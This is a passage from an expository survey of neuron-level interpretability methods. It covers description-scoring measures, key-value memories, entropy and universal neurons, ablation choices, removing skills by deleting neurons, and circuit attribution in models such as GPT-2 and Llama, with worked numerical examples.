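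Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation on a uniform sample, intersection over union, F1, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because neuron activations and concepts are rare. If a neuron fires on one input in a thousand, a description that never applies to anything is still 99.9% accurate.

Bills and colleagues used the top-and-random version of correlation, as did Choi and colleagues. This version failed because extra labels mostly fall on inputs that don't activate the neuron, and a sample weighted towards the inputs that activate it most contains few of those. On neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of a classifier, the uniform version of correlation was the best measure for telling right descriptions from wrong ones, and the top-and-random version was among the worst.

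Even the 88% in the table may overstate how well top-and-random scoring works. The test deletes labels at random, including some from the strongest activations, where the loss is easy to detect. The chess description misses only weaker activations, so none of its errors are as easy to detect.

Human judgement doesn't solve the problem if people see the same skewed sample. Raters usually look at a neuron's strongest inputs and decide whether the description fits. This amounts to measuring recall on those inputs alone, so a description as broad as "animal" would pass. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues call the results of such studies unreliable and propose cheaper ways to have people judge a wider range of inputs.

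### Guarantees and what they assume

A good measure can still give a misleading result if the sample is small. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how large the error can be by treating description as machine learning in reverse. Training starts with a human concept, such as "cat", and searches for a network that matches it on the training data, while describing a neuron starts with part of a network and searches a list of concepts for the best match on a set of test images. Statisticians know how to bound the gap between a network's performance on its training data and on new data, and the same reasoning applies to neuron descriptions.

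For accuracy, the bound is:

margin = √[ln(2 × number of concepts / δ) / (2 × number of images)]

With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured score is within this margin of its true score, the score it would get on unlimited data. The chosen concept is therefore at most two margins worse than the best on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.023, so the chosen concept's accuracy is within about 0.05 of the best.

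Accuracy, however, failed both label tests. Intersection over union passed, but its sample includes only images that activate the neuron or show the concept. If the neuron fires on 500 of the 10,000 images, the margin of error can be as large as 0.10, and the chosen concept could score about 0.2 below the best one. That is a large gap, since even the best examples in *Network Dissection* scored only about 0.3 on this measure, though the paper calculated it from pixels.

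This guarantee of *faithfulness* assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the images are independent random draws from the population of interest. It means only that the chosen concept is nearly the best on the list, which may still be a poor description if the right concept isn't there. The guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of images, and it doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

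The second guarantee concerns *stability*, or whether a different sample would have produced a different label. Yan and colleagues draw a new set of images from the original set, allowing repeats, and choose a label again. They repeat this 100 times and report the smallest group of most frequent labels that covers at least 95 of the runs. For a ResNet-50 image classifier, the most frequent *Network Dissection* label was chosen in 79% of the runs on average. For ConvNeXt, a newer design, the figure was only 28%, so two runs would often have produced different labels.

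The probability that the group contains the right concept can be calculated, assuming that this concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by some fixed margin. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, but they all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative set of images could bias every run in the same way.

These assumptions are hard to check in the cases that matter most. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but really responds to one hospital's markings. If most of the pneumonia patients in the test images came from that hospital, the margin between the two concepts' scores would be very small. If nobody had put hospital markings on the list, the method could return "lung opacity" in all 100 runs.

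### Several descriptions for one neuron

All of these methods produce one description per neuron, which works poorly for polysemantic neurons. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) splits the work among several language-model agents. One drafts a broad description from the neuron's strongest examples, and another breaks it into separate conditions. A clustering step groups similarly worded conditions, and a last agent rewrites one description from each group. It makes up to five rounds of revisions, with eight candidates in each, and keeps the version with the highest simulator score.

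Liu and colleagues tested this system on the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and between two and three in the other models. Rewriting the descriptions raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.33 to 0.39 in Llama's layer 10. Some gain was expected because the last agent keeps the candidate that does best on that same score. They mainly compared the rewritten descriptions with the system's own descriptions before rewriting. Their comparison with the Transluce method shows only five neurons side by side, without scores.

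The method does not guarantee that the list of meanings is complete or that its entries are distinct. It groups descriptions by their wording, so two phrasings of one pattern can count as two meanings. A meaning that appears only at weaker activations never reaches the first agent. For neuron L5/N8893 in Llama, the first drafts included text about calculation, with words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". The final list has six entries, two of them about the start of code comments, and none mentions calculation.

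The agents also don't write new text to test their descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht explain that MAIA, an earlier system for image models, can do the equivalent by generating and editing images, recording how the neuron responds, and using the results to plan the next experiment.

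## Classifying neurons by what they write

The automatic descriptions above cover when a neuron fires. Researchers can learn how it affects the model's predictions from its output vector, without running any text. They multiply the vector by the model's final matrix, the *unembedding* matrix, to get one score per token. When the neuron's activation is positive, tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

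Suppose a model knows only three words and its residual stream has three entries. The unembedding matrix has one row per word: (2, 1, 0) for "tea", (2, −1, 0) for "coffee" and (−2, 0, 0) for "gravel". A neuron has the output vector (0.5, 0.1, 0). Multiplying each row by the output vector gives word scores of 1.1 for "tea", 0.9 for "coffee" and −1.0 for "gravel", so a researcher might call it a hot-drinks neuron. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, show how such scores change the probabilities:

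new probability ∝ old probability × e^(activation × word score)

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. If the three words start out equally likely and the activation is 2, the multipliers are about 9.0, 6.0 and 0.14, and the probabilities become 59%, 40% and 1%. An activation of −1 would instead raise "gravel" to 79%. The text affects the activation but not the word scores. The formula leaves out any effect the neuron's output has on later layers, as well as a rescaling step just before the unembedding matrix.

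Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 120 GPT-2 neurons. One neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". On average, 37% of a neuron's top tokens fitted some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors, so people find some patterns even in noise. The summed output of a whole layer was harder to interpret than single neurons, with only 12% of its top tokens fitting a pattern, not counting patterns of punctuation and very common words.

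### Key-value memories

An earlier paper had linked what a neuron writes to what makes it fire. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each neuron as a stored pair. The *key* is its input weights, which match some pattern in the text, and the *value* is its output vector, which favours the words likely to follow that pattern:

MLP output = Σ f(x · key) × value

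Here x is the residual stream, f is the activation function and the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. For example, a key might match "one ship of the", and its value might make "line" more likely as the next word.

They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, whose neurons have no gates. People examined the passages that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons and found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. In lower layers, the passages often shared only their last word, while in upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

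The evidence for the values is weaker. For each neuron, the researchers compared the word its value promoted most with the word that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and they matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. That is still well above the 0.0004% expected by chance, and the test is strict because only one word out of about 270,000 counts as a match. Some neurons did much better, including one in the last layer that promotes "line", which was the correct next word in 84% of its top 50 passages. The researchers suggest that lower layers may encode words differently, in which case the unembedding matrix is the wrong tool for reading them.

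Researchers still use the key-value account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to the question of whether researchers need sparse autoencoders, and concludes that the key-value memories are nearly as interpretable.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

A neuron that appears in models trained from different random starting weights is less likely to be an accident of one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one copy and every neuron in the other four.

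With so many pairs, some would correlate well by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing each layer's activations, much as in the rotation test on AlexNet. They called a neuron *universal* if its best correlation, averaged over the four other copies, was at least 0.5 higher without the mixing than with it. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with about 4% in the small one. The cutoff is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and models with different designs or training data would probably share fewer neurons.

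Universal neurons fire rarely but strongly, as one would expect if each responds to one thing. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families using several hundred automated tests. Neurons in the most common family each respond to a single word or word fragment, and most are in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that fires most on the letter itself and less on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to grammatical features such as negation, or to topics and places, such as Japan.

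They then classified neurons by the pattern of their word scores. A *prediction* neuron raises a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves most others alone. A *suppression* neuron lowers such a set. A *partition* neuron splits the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Two statistics separate the first two kinds automatically:

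skew = average of [(score − mean) / SD]³

kurtosis = average of [(score − mean) / SD]⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores, and the sign of the skew shows whether those scores are high or low. If a neuron raises 10 tokens out of 1,000 equally and leaves the others alone, its skew is 9.8 and its kurtosis 98. If it lowers them, the skew is −9.8 and the kurtosis is the same. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

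Prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the middle of the network until the very end, where suppression neurons outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues saw this in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They conclude that late layers build predictions by suppressing words as well as promoting them, whereas Geva and colleagues had stressed promotion.

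Some neurons act on attention instead of on words. An attention head gathers information from earlier tokens, using weights that add up to 1. Heads often put nearly all their weight on a marker at the start of the text, which effectively turns them off because the marker contributes very little. In a typical head of GPT-2 medium, it contributes 19 times less than an average token. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose output vectors push heads towards this state. When they removed the contribution of one such neuron in layer 4 from the input to a head in layer 5, the head put less weight on the marker and the head's output grew. A list of the words that this neuron makes more or less likely would not reveal that effect.

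### Neurons that change how sure the model is

Gurnee and colleagues also studied a neuron in the last layer that had unusually large weights but almost no effect on the relative scores of words. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so the weights should have shrunk if the neuron did nothing. They suspected that it changes the model's confidence, and called it an *entropy neuron*. The language-neuron studies calculated entropy from firing rates, but here it is calculated from the probabilities of the next token, so it is high when the model is unsure.

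Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how this happens. Just before the unembedding matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size. In the Llama models, the divisor is the root mean square:

normalised x = x / √(average of the squared entries of x)

GPT-2 subtracts the average entry before dividing, but the effect is similar. A neuron that adds a lot in a direction the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero increases the divisor, which shrinks everything else.

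In the three-word model, the matrix ignores the third entry. If the residual stream is (2, 1, 2), its root mean square is 1.73, and after the division the probabilities are 75.7% for "tea", 23.9% for "coffee" and 0.4% for "gravel". An entropy neuron that adds (0, 0, 4) raises the root mean square to 3.70 and changes the probabilities to 59.9%, 34.9% and 5.2%. "Tea" is still the most likely word, but the entropy rises from 0.58 to 0.83. Applying the matrix directly to this neuron's output vector would give a score of zero for all three words.

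GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and its unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in that space to nearly zero. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the prediction error changed, then repeated this with the normalization divisor held fixed. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, but it removed about 80% of the effect for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2-7B and Phi-2. In Pythia and Gemma it removed only 30–40%, so most of the effect of those models' entropy neurons has some other explanation.

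The neurons seem to hedge the model's predictions. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, for example, makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large errors when the model is confident and wrong. It is especially active when text repeats itself, which makes the next token look easy to predict. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model passages of 100 tokens twice in a row and capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy. Entropy fell by up to 70% on the second copy, and by up to 20% with naturally repeated phrases.

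They also discovered *token-frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. When a model has little information, its predictions move towards the general frequencies of words, and these neurons help control how far. Their effect on word scores can be misleading. One neuron in Pythia-410M brings predictions closer to general word frequencies by lowering the scores of common words and raising those of rare ones, because the model otherwise predicts common words more often than they occur.

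### Dead, token-detecting and positional neurons

Researchers have defined other classes by first looking at when neurons fire. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron that isn't firing has an activation of exactly zero and writes nothing.

Many neurons in the first half of these models were *dead*, meaning they never fired in a varied sample of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% were dead. Some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. One model in the series, which applies normalisation at a different point in each layer than the others do, had no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that small design choices can change how interpretable a model is.

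Among the living neurons in early layers, many are *token detectors*. These fire on at least 95% of the occurrences of one to five tokens, and those tokens account for at least 95% of their activity. The largest model has 5,351 of them. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather", "Weather" and " weather" with a space in front. Other neurons detect particular sequences of two or three tokens. (Researchers call any such sequence an *n-gram*.)

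*Positional neurons* fire according to a token's position in the text, almost regardless of which token it is. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of them switch on and off at regular intervals, each shifted slightly from the next, so that together they cover every position. Models above 6.7 billion parameters have no such alternating neurons. The output vectors of strongly positional neurons don't seem to promote any meaningful set of words, so Voita and colleagues argue that the key-value account can't describe everything an MLP layer does.

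### Consensus and exception neurons

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) assigns roles to 27 of the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Seven *consensus* neurons fire on most ordinary text. One *exception* neuron, number 2123, becomes strongly active mainly when the consensus neurons are not firing, and the other 19 work alongside it.

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) had found the pattern by fitting the best linear approximation to the layer's output on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia. Where the approximation worked well, the seven consensus neurons fired on 75–99% of tokens and neuron 2123 on 0.4%. Where it worked worst, the seven fired on 16–26% and neuron 2123 on 81%. Neuron 2123 fired 94.7% of the time when none of the seven fired, compared with 0.5% when all of them did. None of 1,000 random groups of neurons with broadly similar firing rates showed such a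 large difference.

The number of active consensus neurons also predicts whether the layer improves the model's prediction. According to *Darkness Visible*, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.19 on average when none of the seven fires, but lowers it by 0.02 when all seven fire.

However, the named neurons do not control this. Setting neuron 2123 to zero changes the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1%, so Balogh calls the neuron an indicator, not a cause. Removing all 20 neurons in the exception group raises perplexity by only 2.1%.

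Some of the labels are also doubtful. Stolfo and colleagues, whom Balogh doesn't cite, had already identified at least four of these 20 neurons as entropy neurons, including number 2123. Two of the four belong to a "core" of five neurons that Balogh describes as resetting predictions towards words such as "the" and "in". The core supplies 54% of the size of the layer's output on exception tokens, yet removing it raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Entropy neurons typically have large outputs with little effect on which words the model predicts, so "lowers confidence" may be a better label for at least those two.

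The study covers one layer of a small model from 2019 and one kind of text. Balogh did not find the clean pattern in layer 11 of the medium and large GPT-2, but that layer is in the middle of those models, and their final layers remain untested. The two papers also report different results. The first reports weaker versions of the pattern in five other layers, while the second finds nothing comparable outside the last layer. Neuron 2123's activation exceeds 1 on 6.2% of tokens in the first paper and 11.3% in the second.

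### Comparing the evidence

Some of these classes rest on recorded activations or weights alone, while others have support from interventions.

| Class | How researchers recognise it | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, suppression, partition | Pattern of word scores | Weights, with the same trend across layers in ten models (Gurnee and colleagues) |
| Attention-deactivating | Output vector pushes a head towards the start marker | Removing the neuron from a head's input, in a few examples (Gurnee and colleagues) |
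| Entropy | Large output vector, little effect on relative word scores | Ablation with the divisor free and fixed, in seven models (Stolfo and colleagues) |
| Token-frequency | Effect on scores follows how common words are | Ablation with and without that effect, in three models (Stolfo and colleagues) |
| Dead | Never fires on a large sample | Recorded activations (Voita and colleagues) |
| Token detector | Fires on one to five tokens and little else | Recorded activations and word scores (Voita and colleagues) |
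| Positional | Firing depends on position | Recorded activations in OPT, and later in GPT-2 (Voita and colleagues; Gurnee and colleagues) |
| Consensus and exception | Fire on largely separate sets of tokens | Recorded activations; ablating the exception neuron does almost nothing (Balogh) |

### Where output and input disagree

A neuron can respond to a word and also make it less likely. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that suppress years fire much more often when the next token is a year. An engineer who saw one of these neurons described as firing for years, and increased its activation to get more years, would get fewer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better estimate than any one of them alone.

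Similarly, Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. One neuron in the largest OPT model fires on "school" and its variants, lowers the scores of those words, and raises "girl", "boy" and "district". This makes sense because the residual stream starts out representing the current word and must end up representing the next one, so the model has to remove "school" at some point.

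Gerstner and Schütze measured how common such conflicts are in 12 newer models with gated neurons, using only the weights. They calculated the cosine similarity between each neuron's up weights and its output vector. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. *Enrichment* neurons, with a similarity above 0.5, add more of what they detect, and *depletion* neurons, below −0.5, remove it. Including the gate weights gives six classes, one of which contains neurons that write in a direction unrelated to anything they read. In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early and middle layers and negative towards the end. A description of what makes a neuron fire is therefore most likely to suggest the wrong effect in the last layers, where output vectors are easiest to read as words.

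Neurons that fire on different text can also write much the same thing. In Balogh's layer, the exception neuron's output vector has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the average of the consensus neurons, even though they rarely fire together. Sorting by output would therefore group neurons that sorting by input separates almost perfectly.

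## Switching neurons off, copying them and turning them up

GPT-2's exception neuron fitted its description well, yet the model predicted text almost as accurately without the neuron. To find out how much a model relies on a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activation.

### Choosing a replacement value

Ablation can replace a neuron's activation with zero or with its average. Suppose the activation averages 3 on ordinary text and is 5 on the token under test. *Zero ablation* removes 5 times the neuron's output vector. *Mean ablation* sets the activation to 3, so it removes only 2 times the vector, which is the part specific to this token. If later layers have adapted to the usual 3, zero ablation will disturb them even when the neuron has nothing to do with the task.

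Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, distinguish two ways ablation harms a model. It removes the information the neuron carried, and the replacement value adds noise. Only the lost information reflects the neuron's function. They ablated a random half of the neurons in Mistral 7B's attention heads (which are not MLP neurons). The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 48% when they replaced the activations with zeros, to 50% with each neuron's mean, and to 51% with its most common value. It fell to between 18% and 27% with *resampling*, which copies in activations from an unrelated input, when that input was random or machine-generated text. The measured harm from the same kind of ablation therefore depends heavily on what replaces the activations.

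No replacement value always does the least harm. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was so aggressive that many more components had to stay in the model to preserve its performance. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that replacing a neuron's activation with its mean did more damage in image networks than replacing it with zero. Zeros may have disturbed those networks less because they used ReLU neurons, which often output exactly zero in normal use.

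Activation patching and ablation can give opposite impressions of the same neuron. Suppose a model answers "Rome" whenever at least one of two neurons is active. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the answer, so neither is necessary. But each is sufficient, so copying its activation into a prompt about France would make the model answer "Rome" there too. If the model needed both neurons to be active, removing either would change the answer, and copying only one would have no effect.

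Amplification, a form of steering that multiplies an activation by a factor such as 2 or 4, tests neither necessity nor sufficiency.

### Whether selective neurons matter more

An early use of ablation was to check whether the neurons that are easiest to label are also the most important. Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron in an image classifier favours one class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for other classes) / (highest class average + average for other classes)

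A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. Selectivity is 0 if the neuron responds equally to all classes and 1 if it fires for only one.

Morcos and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. A larger network, trained on ImageNet, didn't depend more on its selective neurons either. They warned that methods based on highly selective neurons may be misleading.

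They also found that relying on few neurons can be a sign that a network will do poorly on new images. Networks that had memorised randomly labelled images lost accuracy much faster as neurons were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst.

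One objection to the selectivity result is that overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. Suppose removing an "airport" neuron makes a network miss ten airports, but also stops it from mistaking ten railway stations for airports. Its overall accuracy would then stay the same. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some neurons matter for accuracy on particular classes, and that single neurons are more specialised by class than random mixtures of neurons. For overall accuracy, the advantage of single neurons over random mixtures was small. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which gains in some classes offset losses in others.

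Removing neurons one at a time can also miss those that have a backup. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result of Morcos's team for single neurons, but found signs that selectivity is beneficial when they removed increasingly large groups of neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Dalvi and colleagues also got a different result in language models, where removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

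### Removing one skill and sparing the rest

If a dangerous skill depended on its own set of neurons, developers could delete it. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tested this idea on computer programming, as a harmless stand-in for skills such as manipulation. They gave each neuron a score:

score = average size of activation on code / (average size of activation on other text + ε)

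The size of an activation is its absolute value, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. The researchers deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores, and repeated. Recalculating matters because other parts of a model often compensate for the deleted neurons.

In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model from 2022, they could reduce accuracy on code by about 80% while reducing accuracy on general text by 20%. When they limited the loss on general text to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Pochinkov's first experiments expressed such results as a *separability* percentage, which is 0 if both skills decline at the same rate and approaches 100 if one can be removed without affecting the other. Larger models reached about 65–75% for code against general text, but only 20–35% for Python against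 other programming languages.

MLP neurons were usually more specialised than attention neurons. In OPT-1.3B, deleting MLP neurons produced a gap of up to 60 percentage points between the loss on code and the loss on general text, compared with 28 points for attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the two gaps were almost the same.

Deletion can also have side effects that are hard to predict. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) deleted neurons from Mistral 7B until its accuracy on one kind of text had fallen by about 20%, then tested it on many others. Deleting neurons for biomedical papers cut its score on a professional medicine exam to 65% of the original, as expected. Deleting neurons for philosophy papers cut its accuracy on proceedings of the European Parliament to 44% of the original, a much bigger loss than deleting the neurons for those proceedings caused.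 Deleting neurons for code raised its score on an abstract algebra exam to 118% of the original, but that exam has only 100 questions, so the gain may be due to chance.

The sets of neurons for different subjects overlapped in a partly similar pattern even in an untrained network with random weights. Pochinkov and colleagues take this as a sign that training refines a structure that exists from the start. It may also mean that the scores partly reflect differences between the texts, regardless of what the network has learned.

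Removing the neurons that seem responsible for a skill sometimes improves that skill. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for neurons that track *semantic roles*, or who did what to whom. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent. They trained four small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters excluding embeddings, and zeroed the weights of up to 20 such neurons per layer. They then finetuned each model to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" and scored how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

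Removing the "agent" neurons changed the score on agent questions by −2.9, −1.9, +1.9 and +14.4 points, in order from the smallest model to the largest. Removing the "time" neurons lowered the score on time questions by 2.4 to 4.9 points at every size. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons go from useful to disruptive as models grow.

The large gain is weak evidence for that. The score rose from 9.6 to 24.0 in a single run. Removing "manner" neurons from the same model raised its overall score by 4.6 points, nearly as much as the 5.8 points from removing agent neurons, so much of the gain may have little to do with agents. Repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia models, with random neurons for comparison, showed a similar trend with size. But the models were finetuned after the neurons were removed, so the experiment tests whether a model needs these neurons to learn the task. A model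 that has already learned it might depend on them differently.

Deleting some neurons may harm coding and spare other text simply because coding is the more fragile skill. Neuroscientists rule out this explanation with a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one region harms only the first skill and damage to another region harms only the second. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied this test to recurrent networks trained on 11 simple tasks. They compared two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger.

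In networks whose activation function was tanh, which squashes every sum to between −1 and 1, removing individual neurons gave a separation score of 0. Rotating the activations first, as in the AlexNet test, and then removing some of the resulting mixtures raised the score to 0.37. A less restricted kind of mixing raised it to 0.47. In networks with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, removing individual neurons gave a score of 0.59. So a skill that a developer can't delete neuron by neuron may still be separable in mixtures of neurons.

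### Scoring a circuit

Deleting neurons until a skill fails gives a rough idea of where it is. Circuit studies aim for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues score such a set with two ratios. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" after "The parents":

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

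completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

"Nothing" means that every neuron under test is set to its average, and "circuit only" means that only those outside the circuit are. The value of m is averaged over many sentences before dividing. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, although the name "completeness" suggests that a higher score is better.

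Suppose m is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 with everything removed, 3.8 with only the circuit left and 0.6 with only the circuit removed. Faithfulness, which measures whether the circuit is sufficient, is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. Completeness, which measures whether the circuit is necessary, is 0.1/3.5, or 0.03. If a second group of neurons could do the same job, removing the circuit would leave m close to 4.0, and completeness would be close to 1 while faithfulness stayed at 0.94.

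Trying every possible circuit is out of the question, so researchers rank neurons by attribution and keep the top ones. The simplest formula is:

attribution = activation × gradient

The gradient is how much m changes per unit of change in the activation. Multiplying an activation of 2 by a gradient of 0.3 gives an attribution of 0.6, the predicted fall in m if the activation dropped to zero. To compare two matched sentences, such as one with "parents" and one with "parent", researchers multiply the gradient by the difference between the activations on the two sentences.

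This prediction assumes that the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is too, although removing the neuron would lower m by 1. *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient over several steps between zero and the neuron's activation. In this example the gradient would be 1 for half of the steps and 0 for the rest, so the attribution would be 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. But each step requires another backward pass through the model, and Arora and colleagues used ten steps.

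They got better results from *RelP*, short for relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass. The model runs as usual, but the gradient calculation treats some quantities as constants: the divisor in each normalization step, the σ(g) part of SiLU, and the attention weights. RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed values, as a gated neuron does with its gate part and its up score. In the earlier example, a gate score of 1 and an up score of 2 gave an activation of 1.46. Without the halving, the gate part and the up score would each get 1.46 of credit, which adds up to twice the activation. Halving gives each 0.73, so the total matches the activation. The total credit therefore stays the same as it passes back through the layers. These shortcuts affect only the ranking, because the ablations that test a circuit use the original model.

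### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tried this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They used four kinds of template, from simple phrases like "The parents" to ones with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences per template and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs.

Earlier circuit studies had generally used "neurons" to mean the entries of the MLP's output vector, and these had looked much worse than sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP's hidden units, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the output entries did when both were selected with Integrated Gradients. One hidden unit typically contributes to most of the output's 4,096 entries, so a circuit made of output entries must keep a large share of them to preserve that unit's effect. Arora and colleagues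 also point to the nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit, which is the reason Gurnee's team gave for expecting MLP neurons to carry separate meanings.

RelP then closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. In a model with 458,752 neurons, roughly 200 were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Agreement in short template sentences is an easy case, though, and a circuit of 200 neurons is still hard for a person to follow. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness.

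Their state-capital experiment, which included the neuron that could change the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", used the related chat model. For the question about Dallas, RelP found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". One Dallas neuron's description is about various places in Texas, and one "say Austin" neuron is described as responding to words ending in "un".

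Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted its label. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. An earlier study of another model had found the same six categories with a different method, but Arora and colleagues knew those categories when they chose the 23 neurons. They also chose which one factor to show for each group. The changes in the model's answers support the groups' labels, but they don't show what the other 234 neurons do.

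### Finding groups without choosing a behaviour

Studies like these begin with a task that a researcher thought of. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead began with ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they calculated activation times gradient at the last token for every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, with the log-probability of the model's top prediction as m. They ignored the sign and recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

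Shilov and colleagues then built a graph that links two neurons if both are recorded for the same prompts more often than expected by chance. If one neuron is recorded for 1% of prompts and another for 2%, both should be recorded by chance for about 0.02%, or 2,000 of the ten million. If both are recorded for 20,000, the graph links them strongly. They used a standard algorithm to divide the graph into *communities* of neurons strongly linked to each other, ran it at six levels of detail, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

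To test a community on new prompts, they measured how far an ablation moved the model's predictions:

divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's normal probability, q is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the model normally gives one token 90% and another 10%, an ablation that makes them equally likely produces a divergence of 0.37, and one that swaps their probabilities produces 1.76.

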